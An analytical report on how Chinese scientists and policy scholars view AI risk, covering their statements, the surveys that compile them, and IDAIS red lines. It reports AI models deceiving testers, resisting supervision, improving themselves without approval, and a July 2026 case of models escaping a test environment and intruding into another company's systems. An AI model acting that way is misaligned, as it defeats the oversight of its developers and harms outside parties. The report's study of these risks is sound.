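# Zhang Ya-Qin and other Chinese voices on AI risk: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and the Beijing Academy of AI

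## The people, their posts and the surveys that group them together

Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) is a Chinese-American engineer and executive who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) after long careers at Microsoft and Baidu. Since 2023 he has warned in public that advanced AI could do severe harm. Several other senior people in China have done the same, including Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy; Zeng Yi, who works on AI ethics; and Zhang Hongjiang and Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research laboratory. People who do not read Chinese mostly know the six through translations, reports and lists of quotations from only a few organisations and authors.

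In this report, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system, such as a cyberattack. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across most kinds of mental work, and superintelligence would far exceed them.

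### Six careers

Zhang Ya-Qin, born in 1966, studied at the University of Science and Technology of China and took his doctorate at George Washington University. He spent 16 years at Microsoft, where he ran the laboratory Microsoft Research Asia for a time, and was president of the search company Baidu from 2014 to 2019. He is now chair professor of AI science at Tsinghua. It is unclear whether he still runs AIR. His title is "Founding Dean" on the institute's staff page, Tsinghua University's *Ya-Qin Zhang*, but "Dean" in the university's profile of him on the site of its Institute for AI International Governance. The longer title need not mean that he has stepped down, because CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a notice from a research centre at Berkeley, already used it in October 2023, when Zhang and Yao helped to convene the first of the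 International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). His earliest known warning about AI is from the same year, when he compared it with nuclear technology in the Chinese magazine *Internet Weekly*.

Andrew Yao (姚期智) holds doctorates in physics and computer science and taught at American universities before moving in 2004 to Tsinghua, where he became dean of the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. He won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 2000, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as China's only winner. In June 2023, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1*, he and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed on stage how countries might cooperate before an arms race over AGI begins.

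Xue Lan (薛澜) is the only one of the six who came to AI from public policy, the field of his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and the Carnegie Endowment describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. In October 2023, Xue, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin co-wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* with Bengio, Hinton and colleagues. This early consensus paper warned of misuse and an irreversible loss of human control.

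Zeng Yi (曾毅) made his career at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he worked on brain-inspired AI, and his posts have changed the most. In November 2023 the Global Times listed him as a professor at the Academy, director of the Center for Long-term AI and member of a UN advisory body on AI. By July 2026 he was a chair professor at Renmin University's Gaoling School of AI and head of a Beijing institute for AI safety and governance, according to *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026), a report from the news site Guancha (观察者网). He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in the largest AI experiments, and four months later he spoke about human extinction at the UN Security Council.

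Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) helped found Microsoft Research Asia, ran the software company Kingsoft until 2016 and became the founding chairman of BAAI. He has since moved into finance, and in September 2026 Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* introduced him as an investment partner at Source Code Capital, a venture capital firm. He spoke publicly with Russell at a Chinese AI conference about AGI safety and Russell's book *Human Compatible*, an early sign of his interest in the subject.

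Huang Tiejun (黄铁军), a professor of computer science at Peking University and the chairman and former president of BAAI, has the longest record of the six. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Logogram, traces it back to a 2015 article. In that article, which was hopeful on the whole, Huang found no fundamental barrier to a "superbrain" that surpasses the human one, and left open whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2021 he and six colleagues published a paper on the security risks of AGI, one of the first substantial Chinese treatments of the subject.

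These six people have close professional ties. Three are at Tsinghua, where Zhang Ya-Qin is also an academic member of the institute that Xue heads. Two have chaired BAAI, and the two Zhangs both worked at Microsoft Research Asia. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six people with no such ties.

### Anquan: safety, security and political content

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which have come to mean different things in English-language AI policy. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, defines safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI, from accidents or misuse, and security as protection of the AI systems themselves against attack. The phrase 人工智能安全 covers both. Concordia's translators write "AI safety/security" when the context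 doesn't make clear which is meant.

In official documents, *anquan* also covers the political content of what a model writes. In February 2024, for example, TC260, the national standards body for cybersecurity, finalised a standard for generative AI. It told providers to be careful with models able to deceive people or copy themselves, and it listed among the main *anquan* risks output that violates core socialist values or incites the subversion of state power. The tests are almost all for political content. Providers must check at least 4,000 samples of training data and 96% must comply, whereas *The State of AI Safety in China* notes no concrete measures for deception or self-replication. A reader who saw only the lines on deception would think that China had begun to regulate loss of control, when the rest of the standard reads as a censorship rule.

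Analysts disagree about how far the meaning of *anquan* has shifted. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment holds that its loose definition in policy documents has begun to include international concerns such as existential risk, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that China cares about the same safety risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more cautious. Its main example of imagined convergence is a pledge on AI *anquan* that large Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. The wide sense of the word has persisted since then. In September 2026 China's minister of state security named six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

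So the word alone is weak evidence of what a speaker fears. Narrower terms, such as *shikong* (失控, loss of control) or 生存风险 (existential risk), are stronger evidence. Scholars writing in DigiChina's *Forum* read President Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026 in this way. One of them observed that official safety language may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and found it notable that Xi used *shikong* about AI. Even that left it unclear whether China's leaders worry about models with the wrong goals.

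### How the surveys are made

Concordia AI does most of the compiling. It describes itself as independent of any government, but it works with some of the people and institutions it covers. It co-hosted the forum at BAAI's June 2023 conference where Yao and Huang spoke, and it has a seat among the experts of a government-backed industry alliance. In 2023 it launched a newsletter on Chinese policy and research and a website, Chinese Perspectives on AI, with English translations of leading Chinese thinkers' writing on AI risk. It also keeps a public database of technical papers and publishes the *State of AI Safety in China* reports, which began in October 2023.

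Concordia uses set criteria to select papers and laboratories. The database behind its 2024 report holds papers on frontier AI safety from April 2023 to May 2024 that had a substantial Chinese contribution. Concordia assumed that each paper's last two or three authors had probably guided the work, and it counted a group as "key" if at least one of its researchers held that position on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, down from thirteen in the first report. The number fell because the first report had a much lower threshold, even though output was rising from about 6 papers a month to nearly 15.

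The chapter on expert views in *The State of AI Safety in China* has no such rule. Concordia presents "a small but influential group" and sorts their recent statements under four themes: international coordination, funding for safety research, biological security, and talks or articles in Communist Party venues. Zhang Ya-Qin appears under funding with Zhang Hongjiang and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, because all three wanted companies to reserve a minimum share of staff or funds for safety. Xue appears under coordination, as an IDAIS signatory. The themes follow the news of the preceding six months, so a person's place in them shows what he had recently spoken about but is a poor guide to what worries him most.

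The latest edition came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive companion website, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) lists its main counts as 57 frontier safety papers in April 2026, against about 36 in June 2025, and 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. These counts don't measure how many senior scientists share Zhang's fears.

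Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compare what experts in the two countries say. For China, they searched in simplified Chinese, starting with the usual term for AGI and adding terms they found along the way, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment". They gave priority to officials and to scholars at institutions that advise the government, and they kept statements that acknowledge extreme risks. They did not examine how likely such risks are or who disputes them. They acknowledge that their method was subjective and that they did not try to be comprehensive.

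*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) has the narrower purpose of collecting statements that show a Chinese wish to coordinate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, published the first edition in April 2026. The July edition added Xi's speech, and the 13 October update added a passage on self-improving AI from TC260's newest safety framework.

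The Logogram essay covers fewer people but includes more of what each has said. Its author picked Huang, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua because they are among the most vocal scientists on safety yet get less attention in Western media than some others. The sources are mostly speeches and articles in Chinese. The author also argues with the scientists, which the other compilers seldom do. For example, the author finds the 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote meandering and in places confused, partly because it uses "consciousness" for two quite different things.

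| Collection | What gets a statement in | Which of the six appear by name |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, expert chapter, May 2024 | Recent and notable, by theme | Xue, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zhang Hongjiang |
| Wasil and Durgin, 2024 | Acknowledges extreme risk; speaker close to policy | Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng (quoted); Yao and Zhang Hongjiang (as signatories) |
| MIRI, October 2026 | Shows a wish to coordinate | Yao, Xue, Zeng |
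| Logogram essay, 2026 | Vocal scientist with less Western coverage | Huang |

None of the six appears in all four surveys. Zhang Ya-Qin is probably missing from the MIRI brief because MIRI found its scientists through CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. MIRI introduces Yao, Xue and Zeng as leaders of that network.

### What a collection of quotations can establish

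Such collections show that people of some standing hold a given view. This is useful because American officials and analysts have at times assumed that nobody in China discusses these risks, and a single authentic quotation from Yao is enough to disprove that.

The collections cannot show how common the view is. A search for "existential risk" finds people who use the phrase and misses any professor who thinks the idea too far-fetched to mention. Wasil and Durgin write of an "influential minority" of scholars, a qualification that others tend to drop when they repeat the quotations. The MIRI brief is even more selective. Lee (2026) recounts in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Beijing's foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow frontier development as "fearmongering" in September 2026. MIRI updated its brief some weeks later and left that out.

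Surveys of Chinese views on AI vary with their compilers' interests. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, a collection of translations from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes an article that presents AI leadership as a tool of American hegemony. Concordia AI, to its credit, also reports unwelcome findings. Its *AI Safety in China #24* covered a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledges the risk of losing control of AGI but ranks it a medium-to-low priority because it considers the event unlikely in the near term.

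The collections also draw on one another. Wasil and Durgin quote four Chinese scholars by name, including Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng, all from Concordia's translation site. MIRI uses the same site for Zeng's remark that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants. The same warning in three places may therefore come from a single translation. Wasil and Durgin probably also cite Huang without naming him. They attribute a sentence about an intelligence explosion to scientists at Peking University, and the paper they cite for it matches the one he co-wrote in 2021.

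In a brief, MIRI writes that Yao, Xue and Zeng have all expressed concern about the "deadly potential" of superhuman AI. It supports this with quotations from Yao and Zeng, but it quotes Xue only as complaining that international agreements on AI are fragmented. The claim about Xue may well be fair, since he put his name to the 2023 consensus paper, but the brief does not support it.

Only polling could show how common these views are, and there is little of it. Concordia found one new relevant poll for its 2024 report. In that poll, 63% of respondents agreed that AI's continued development might lead to loss of control. The respondents were members of the public, and over two-thirds were under 35.

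A harsher objection is that the statements are meant to make China look careful to foreigners while its laboratories press on. The Logogram essay has a good reply. Most of what it cites was in Chinese on local platforms, and much of it was spoken to wholly Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, so foreigners were an unlikely audience. The author allows for other motives. Scientists may want to seem like far-sighted members of a global elite, or may repeat a line because they were told to, and few will contradict the Party. But where the leadership has not settled its view, scholars have considerable room to say what they think.

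The reply fits some of the six better than others. It fits Huang, who wrote about a superbrain in Chinese years before foreign governments took an interest, and Zhang Ya-Qin's article in *Internet Weekly*. It fits the MIRI list poorly, because nearly everything there comes from the UN, Davos, a summit or some other international setting. The strongest examples supporting it come from outside the group. Late in 2023 the computer scientist Gao Wen, who had once briefed Xi on AI, warned in newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's Publicity Department that AGI might lead to human extinction.

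## What they fear: misuse, loss of control and extinction

Zhang Ya-Qin divides AI into three kinds and expects each to be more dangerous than the last. Information intelligence works with language, images, sound and video. Physical intelligence runs cars, robots, drones, factories and power grids, and biological intelligence connects models to brains, bodies and other living things.

### From screens to machines and bodies

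Zhang made the argument at the China Development Forum in Beijing in March 2024, according to Yicai's *10% of AI Budget Should Be Earmarked for Risk, Tsinghua Professor Says*. He thought people could still manage the usual harms from models that stay in the virtual world, which are errors and false information. The risk rises quickly once developers connect the same software to robots, drones and brain-computer interfaces, and rises again when economic, financial and military systems come to rely on AI.

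In a text on AIR's website from about the same time, Zhang gives a different top layer. He places finance and the military in the middle layer, alongside machines and living bodies. He writes that a model there would pose a great risk if it got out of control or bad actors exploited it, and he expects this risk to grow exponentially as such fields adopt large models widely. At the top he puts existential risk, which he compares in scale to nuclear weapons and pandemics. If the danger depends on where people deploy AI, they can limit it by keeping models out of power grids and weapons. A threat to the whole species requires some further step, which Zhang doesn't explain in either version. He writes that AI is still at an early stage and that people who recognise the risk can change its direction.

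By 2025 his emphasis had shifted. The journal 科技导报 (*Science & Technology Review*) opened an issue with an editorial under his byline, *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seizing AI's great opportunity", 2025). Zhang raises the risk rating for malicious use in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields from "low" to "medium", without saying whose scale he is using. He writes that deception, escape from constraints and resistance to human supervision are becoming more prominent, especially as new model versions come out. Agents, meaning systems that pursue goals on their own over many steps, could set off chain reactions that are hard to predict. All of this can happen in software, without a robot or implant, which makes it harder to treat information intelligence as the manageable kind.

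### His dates and his optimism

Zhang gives his most detailed timeline in *人工智能发展的一些观点* ("Some views on the development of AI"), which he dated 6 June 2024. He expected AGI in 15 to 20 years, between 2039 and 2044. On the way, each kind of intelligence would pass what he calls a "new Turing test".

| Kind of intelligence | Zhang's window in June 2024 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 0–5 years | 2029 |
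| Physical | 0–10 years | 2034 |
| Biological | 0–20 years | 2044 |

He does not define the test in general. For driverless cars, it means being at least ten times as safe as human drivers and driving as smoothly as an experienced one. The text on AIR's website is less precise and puts AGI ten or even twenty years away. According to a June 2026 headline in 第一财经, Yicai's Chinese edition, he said physical AI was still five years from its "ChatGPT moment". That would be about 2031, within the window he gave two years earlier.

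Zhang has also made forecasts that hardly sound like warnings. In an interview reported in March 2026 by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, he was optimistic that in about ten years people might work only two days a week without losing pay. He also predicted that robots could outnumber people by around 2035. He had already made the robot forecast in the 2024 text on AIR's website that contains his warning about existential risk.

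The optimism is consistent with the warning. Both assume that AI will become very capable and widespread, and Zhang treats the good outcome as conditional, telling the same interviewer that governance, ethics and human choices will shape how people use the technology. Someone who expects large gains from AI also has more reason to care whether it goes wrong.

Zhang's specific predictions are harder to reconcile with his fears. He presents a world with more robots than people as part of a pleasant future, although by his own reasoning the risk would already have risen steeply by then. In the 2025 editorial, he predicts that about 80% of the industry will be open source and welcomes this as a spur to innovation. He does not discuss how open release affects the risk of malicious use, which he has just raised to "medium".

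His aims for the technology may also have shifted. In 2024 he wanted AI that would surpass human intelligence and also be kind. In *对话张亚勤：AI不是泡沫，但AI公司有泡沫*, a conversation mostly about robots and investment, he told Hai (2026) that AI need not imitate or surpass people. He has continued to warn about the risks. On 23 November 2026 the portal NetEase carried an interview with him under a headline against ever looking only at AI's opportunities and ignoring its risks.

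### Uranium, radium and the limits of the comparison

In 2023, Zhang compared AI with nuclear technology to make a point about discovery. He wrote that if humankind had a choice, "perhaps it would be best not to discover dangerous ..." (translation quoted by Wasil and Durgin). These materials have already been discovered, so people can only manage them. His later comparison of AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics is a separate claim about the size of the danger.

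In *AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), an account of his television conversation with Yicai's editor-in-chief, Xue Lan argues that an important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that people know fully what nuclear weapons do, whereas much about AI remains unknown. Su and Jia (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, object to the analogy more broadly. They think it leads people to overlook real differences in how the two technologies work and do harm, and to see AI as a Cold War contest between two rivals, which leaves everyone else out.

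The first of their objections applies to Zhang's nuclear comparison. The comparison suits misuse, where a person decides to do the damage, but it is a poor guide to loss of control because uranium does not deceive its inspectors or resist supervision. By 2025, Zhang was writing that AI models increasingly do.

### What people will do with it

All six worry about misuse or other harm from how people use AI, and they have more concrete evidence for this fear than for the others. Xue cites a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024, in which criminals used AI-generated images of company executives to persuade an employee to transfer about HK$200 million. Yao's example in 2024 was data security, which he thought AI had made 100 times harder to manage, according to Sun (2024). He did not explain the figure, which is best read as emphasis.

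The most precise prediction came from the fifth IDAIS meeting, which Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and other scientists attended in London in April 2026. According to AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), the participants warned that on current trends non-state actors with limited technical ability could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year. That is much sooner than any date in Zhang's own timeline, and the danger lies entirely in information intelligence.

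Zhang Hongjiang told Yicai in *专访张宏江* (2026) that open-weight models carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones because they are easy to fine-tune. This view is in some tension with Zhang Ya-Qin's enthusiasm for open source in the 2025 editorial.

Huang Tiejun is more interested in slow harm. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* recounts that he separates sudden dangers that alert everyone at once, such as the first atomic bomb, from gradual ones that are hard to measure, such as pollution from chemical fertiliser. He counts the flood of poor machine-written text as gradual. Xue's similar category, "systemic risk", covers AI's effects on different parts of society. He thinks this risk is only starting to appear, because society has not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale.

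### Harm that nobody designed

Zhang Hongjiang sorts the dangers of large models by intention. Bad people may exploit a model, a designer may build malice into it, or a model with harmless purposes may do unexpected damage while carrying out a task. He fears the third kind most, because such a model can plan its own behaviour without recognising that it is risky.

Zhang Hongjiang's evidence is an incident in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. He thought the incident important less for the harm it did than because nobody had designed the models to be malicious. It is good evidence for his claim, and it also counts against treating information intelligence as manageable, since the models attacked another company without needing a body.

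He finds the growing ability of AI models alarming for the same reason. A general model with no special training won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, outperforming most professionals in a specialist field. He said that an IQ above 140 combined with a vast store of knowledge is frightening, but he does not think today's frontier models are out of control.

Yao worries about deception. In June 2025, in a remark that MIRI quotes, he warned: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." The quotation doesn't include a reason. A month later, in Yicai's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he said he expects deception to be hard to rule out because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design. Mathematicians can often prove what a conventional algorithm will do for every permitted input.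 Nobody can do this for a large trained network, so developers rely on tests, which a deceptive model can pass without being safe.

Zeng Yi instead attributes AI's bad behaviour to the internet text it learns from. At a forum in Beijing on 25 July 2026, he described AI as a mirror of human society and said that models reproduce the statistical patterns of that text and have formed no values of their own. His team has catalogued 176 kinds of negative human behaviour. Current models show fewer than 30 of them, according to *人工智能安全风险凸显* (2026), a China News Service report, and Zeng concludes that many risks have yet to surface.

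The count supports a weaker conclusion. If models mirror human behaviour, the missing behaviours may appear with a different prompt or a more capable model. They may also be missing because training removed them, or because they require a body, a family or a career. The news report does not name the models or explain what counted as showing a behaviour, and either could change the count greatly.

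If deception comes with intelligence, as Yao suggests, it should get worse as models improve, even with training data free of deception. Better data and moral training should reduce it if Zeng is right that it comes from human text.

### Losing control, or giving it away

Zeng has the bleakest view of the six. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He said the long-term risk exists because people have not given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one may take decades. He returned to the short-term risk at the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026, saying that people have not yet found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses, 观察者网 reported.

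Zeng also doubts that today's systems are intelligent at all. In the Security Council speech, as Concordia AI noted, he argued that generative models lack real understanding. The two views are compatible because, in his account, much of the danger comes from people. He told the World Peace Forum that nobody will ever build a mathematically safe AI, so people should never let it make their decisions. People lose control when they want to give up responsibility, and he expects that to begin with agents. This can happen even with a system of limited intelligence if its users trust it too much. In May 2023 he told Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, that generative models were developing fast enough to turn a potential risk into an actual one within weeks.

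Xue discussed the same subject in an interview with the People's Daily in late July 2026. Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on China, translated the interview under a headline about AI's challenge to human agency. Xue was less pessimistic than his interviewer. Asked whether people would surrender their creativity to machines, he acknowledged "cognitive offloading", the habit of handing mental work to technology, but saw no reason why curiosity and creativity should become obsolete if people actively learn to master the tools. He accepts the popular description of AI as a partner, provided that humans keep ultimate control.

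He calls loss of control "the most concerning" category. He described a cycle in which AI improves itself without further involvement from engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it might become. He said people must avoid that stage. In the television conversation three weeks later, he spoke of a critical line beyond which the danger could not be contained.

Huang reached this point earlier, in a 2015 article that counted self-improvement among the forces that would carry machines past the human brain. He has kept to a date of about 2045 for AGI. At BAAI's conference in June 2023 he discussed how hard it would be for people to control something more intelligent than themselves. He thought people knew too little about building safe AI to close the discussion. In 2021 he and his co-authors had blamed models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability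 of consciousness", by which they seem to have meant an AI that becomes aware of its situation and evades human control.

### The argument for loss of control, premise by premise

None of the six has set out the whole argument in the statements discussed here. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will come to outperform people at most kinds of mental work.
2. Developers cannot ensure that these systems do only what people intend.
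3. The systems will have enough access to computers, machines or institutions to do great harm.
4. People will fail to notice the harm or stop it in time.
5. The harm could extend to extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

In the table, "argues" means that a person gives a reason or an example, and "asserts" that he states the point without one.

| | Outperforms people | Unintended behaviour | Access | People fail to stop it | Extinction or collapse |
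|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Argues | Asserts | Argues | Unstated | Asserts |
| Yao | Asserts | Argues | Unstated | Attributes it to other experts | Asserts |
| Xue | Argues that it could happen | Unstated | Unstated | Argues | Unstated |
| Zeng | Doubts it of current models | Argues | Argues | Argues | Argues |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Argues | Argues | Implies | Unstated | Asserts |
| Huang | Argues | Argues | Unstated | Argues | Of two minds |

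Zhang Ya-Qin contributes the premise about AI's access to robots, power grids and military systems. This helps explain how a clever program could do physical damage, which Yao and Xue say little about. He says less about why people could not simply switch the system off.

That premise is the hardest to support from experience. The Hugging Face incident involved unintended behaviour and access to another company's systems, but OpenAI found out and acknowledged what had happened. Xue and Huang therefore reason about systems far more capable than today's, arguing that people who cannot understand a system may not know when to intervene. Zeng's version needs less speculation, since people already hand decisions to software. The loss of control he describes is also easier to reverse, because people can usually take a decision back while they still understand what the system is doing.

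Huang is divided over how AGI will turn out. His 2021 paper probably contains the warning that an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of self-improvement, would be catastrophic by default. Elsewhere he has described AGI's mission as guarding and expanding human civilisation, with machines going into space while people watch over the earth.

### Who signed the extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 370 experts and industry figures had signed it at the launch. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) identified the three from China as Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant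 professor at Tsinghua. The Center stated in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* that it had confirmed the signatures by email or in person, so they are probably genuine.

The Center's 2024 page does not list Yao, Xue, Zhang Hongjiang or Huang, but it showed only part of the full list, so their absence is weak evidence of disagreement. Yao and Zhang Hongjiang signed the IDAIS statement of March 2024, which allowed for "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". DIGITIMES reported that Yao also signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a pause in the development of superintelligence. Xue joined Zeng on a panel in Washington in April 2026. According to I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), the panel's speakers called uncontrollable AI a plausible outcome.

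People who signed the 2023 statement did not commit themselves to a probability, a date or a cause. Someone who fears only that terrorists will use AI to design a pandemic could sincerely sign it. Zhang's comparison of existential risk with nuclear weapons and pandemics closely resembles the statement's wording, and he may well have taken it from there. That would explain why he puts existential risk at the top of his scheme without describing any steps that lead to it.

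## What they ask of AI developers, alone and together

Zhang Ya-Qin is more concrete about remedies than about how AI could end humanity. In his paper of 6 June 2024, he made five recommendations for governing AI. Companies and ministries could start on most of them without agreeing on how likely extinction is.

### Zhang's five recommendations

Zhang would begin by grading large models by level and type and setting rules for each use, with strict safety standards for medicine and driverless cars. He wants tests to cover safety, but the measures he lists are accuracy, response speed, resource use and privacy, and a model that deceives its testers could do well on all four.

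To make it easier to see who is behind an AI system, he would also have companies label digital humans and other AI products, as they label advertisements. Every robot would have an identified owner, a person or a company, who is responsible if something goes wrong, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. This suits robots, which somebody buys and keeps, better than software agents that run on open-weight models, because anyone can copy those models without registering the copy.

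His third recommendation is that companies, national foundations and research institutes spend at least 10% of what they invest in large models on research into AI's risks. He includes policy research as well as technical work, such as making models easier to interpret.

The red lines in Zhang's paper would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval and help, and from unduly increasing their own power and influence. Earlier in the paper, though, he lists agents that upgrade and optimise themselves to a high degree among five directions in which large models will develop. The two passages are consistent only if people approve and assist each upgrade, and he doesn't explain who would do that or how they would keep up.

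The last recommendation is international: joint laboratories, common technical standards and a mechanism for coordination.

Zhang had made an earlier version of this demand at the China Development Forum on 24 March 2024. Yicai Global reported that he wanted developers to set aside 10% of their funds for research, but the official summary of the panel includes no figure. By June he had extended the demand to public funders.

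### Xue Lan on the people who would enforce the rules

Xue Lan, who spoke on the same panel, argued that AI changes quickly, while every new law has to go through rounds of argument and consultation. Officials do not know what risks the technology may bring, and companies do not know what worries officials most, which sometimes results in "common ignorance" (共同无知).

Xue also thought that misusing AI is cheap and guarding against it is expensive. He probably meant that prevention costs far more than misuse, although the literal wording of the official summary is that prevention costs far more than the harm AI might do, which would be an argument against prevention.

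Xue wanted more safety research, "agile governance" (rules that officials revise as the technology changes) and self-regulation by companies. His diagnosis is a problem for Zhang's grading scheme, because an official who doesn't know what a model can do can't grade it correctly. A spending floor requires much less of the state, since an accountant can check it. But Xue's point about costs also counts against his own reliance on self-regulation, because a company has a reason to do too little if it pays for prevention while other people suffer the misuse.

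### Ten percent or one third

Five months before the forum, Zhang had endorsed a much larger figure at the first IDAIS meeting, held near Oxford in October 2023. In a statement that CHAI published in full, the scientists there called on leading developers to spend at least one third of their AI research and development (R&D) budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. Zhang, Yao, Xue and their co-authors also asked large companies and public funders to devote a third to safety in "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", the version of their consensus paper that *Science* published in May 2024.

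If a developer spends $3 billion a year on AI R&D, devoting one third to safety would mean $1 billion, or one dollar for every two spent on everything else. Devoting ten percent would mean $300 million, or one dollar for every nine.

However, Zhang's 10% applies to investment in large models, which might include chips and data centres. If the same developer invests $10 billion a year in large models, 10% of that is also $1 billion. The two demands could therefore be equal or differ more than threefold, depending on how the company counts its investment. If allowed to choose, a company would presumably use the smaller base.

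Zhang's two figures are consistent because both are minimums. He may have thought that Chinese companies would find 10% easier to accept. The definition of safety spending matters at least as much as the percentage. A Chinese developer could try to count the political testing it already has to do on its models, and reach the target without any new work on loss of control.

In September 2026, Zhang Hongjiang recalled a Berkeley professor asking at the Oxford meeting what share of research money for nuclear power goes to safety. His interviewer guessed 95%. Zhang thought current funding for AI safety was far too low, though he gave no percentage of his own. He told Yicai Global that testing models for reliability and security should come before extending what they can do.

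### Five meetings and their signatories

IDAIS has met five times. The table uses the signature lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. For London, it uses Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), which names only two of the six.

| | Oxford, Oct 2023 | Beijing, Mar 2024 | Venice, Sept 2024 | Shanghai, July 2025 | London, Apr 2026 |
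|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Yao | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xue | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Zeng | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not named |
| Huang | No | Yes | No | No | Not named |

Zhang Ya-Qin is not on the Venice list, but *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the American research non-profit FAR.AI, lists him as a signatory. He was certainly involved in the meeting, since *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes him on it. The Venice list may be incomplete, since it also omits the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, whom FAR.AI lists as a signatory.

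Only the Beijing statement has all six names. Huang probably signed only that statement because he chaired BAAI, which co-hosted the meeting. The three who signed in Shanghai all work at Tsinghua. Anyone whose name is missing from a statement may simply not have attended.

The Oxford signatories wanted governments to register every model above a set level of capability, including open-source copies and derivatives. Outside auditors would check developers' security and the safety of their models. Developers would also have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems would behave. Zhang's grading scheme depends largely on where people use a model, so a very capable model that nobody has yet put to use might escape its strict rules. The Oxford signatories would have governments register such a model when a developer creates it.

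In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the scientists meeting in Venice asked states to prepare jointly for emergencies caused by AI models, to require assurance that advanced systems are safe, and to support research into independently checking developers' safety claims.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the Shanghai statement as mostly familiar, except that its signatories no longer treated the danger as largely in the future. They wrote that some existing models had already shown both the ability and the inclination to undermine developers' efforts to keep them safe and under control. They wanted developers to test models before release and monitor them afterwards, and they also asked for red lines that outsiders can verify and research into systems that are safe by design.

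### The Beijing red lines and the July 2026 incident

The red lines in Zhang's paper come from the Beijing meeting of March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) summarises them as a ban on developing certain kinds of system. The full statement has five lines, two of which include thresholds that the summary omits. The line on cyberattacks covers attacks that an AI system can carry out by itself and that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm. The line on deception covers systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross any of the other four lines.

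His interviewer paraphrased Zhang Hongjiang, who signed the statement, as fearing that AI had already crossed some of these lines in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The subheading above the paraphrase is more definite: AI "has crossed the red line".

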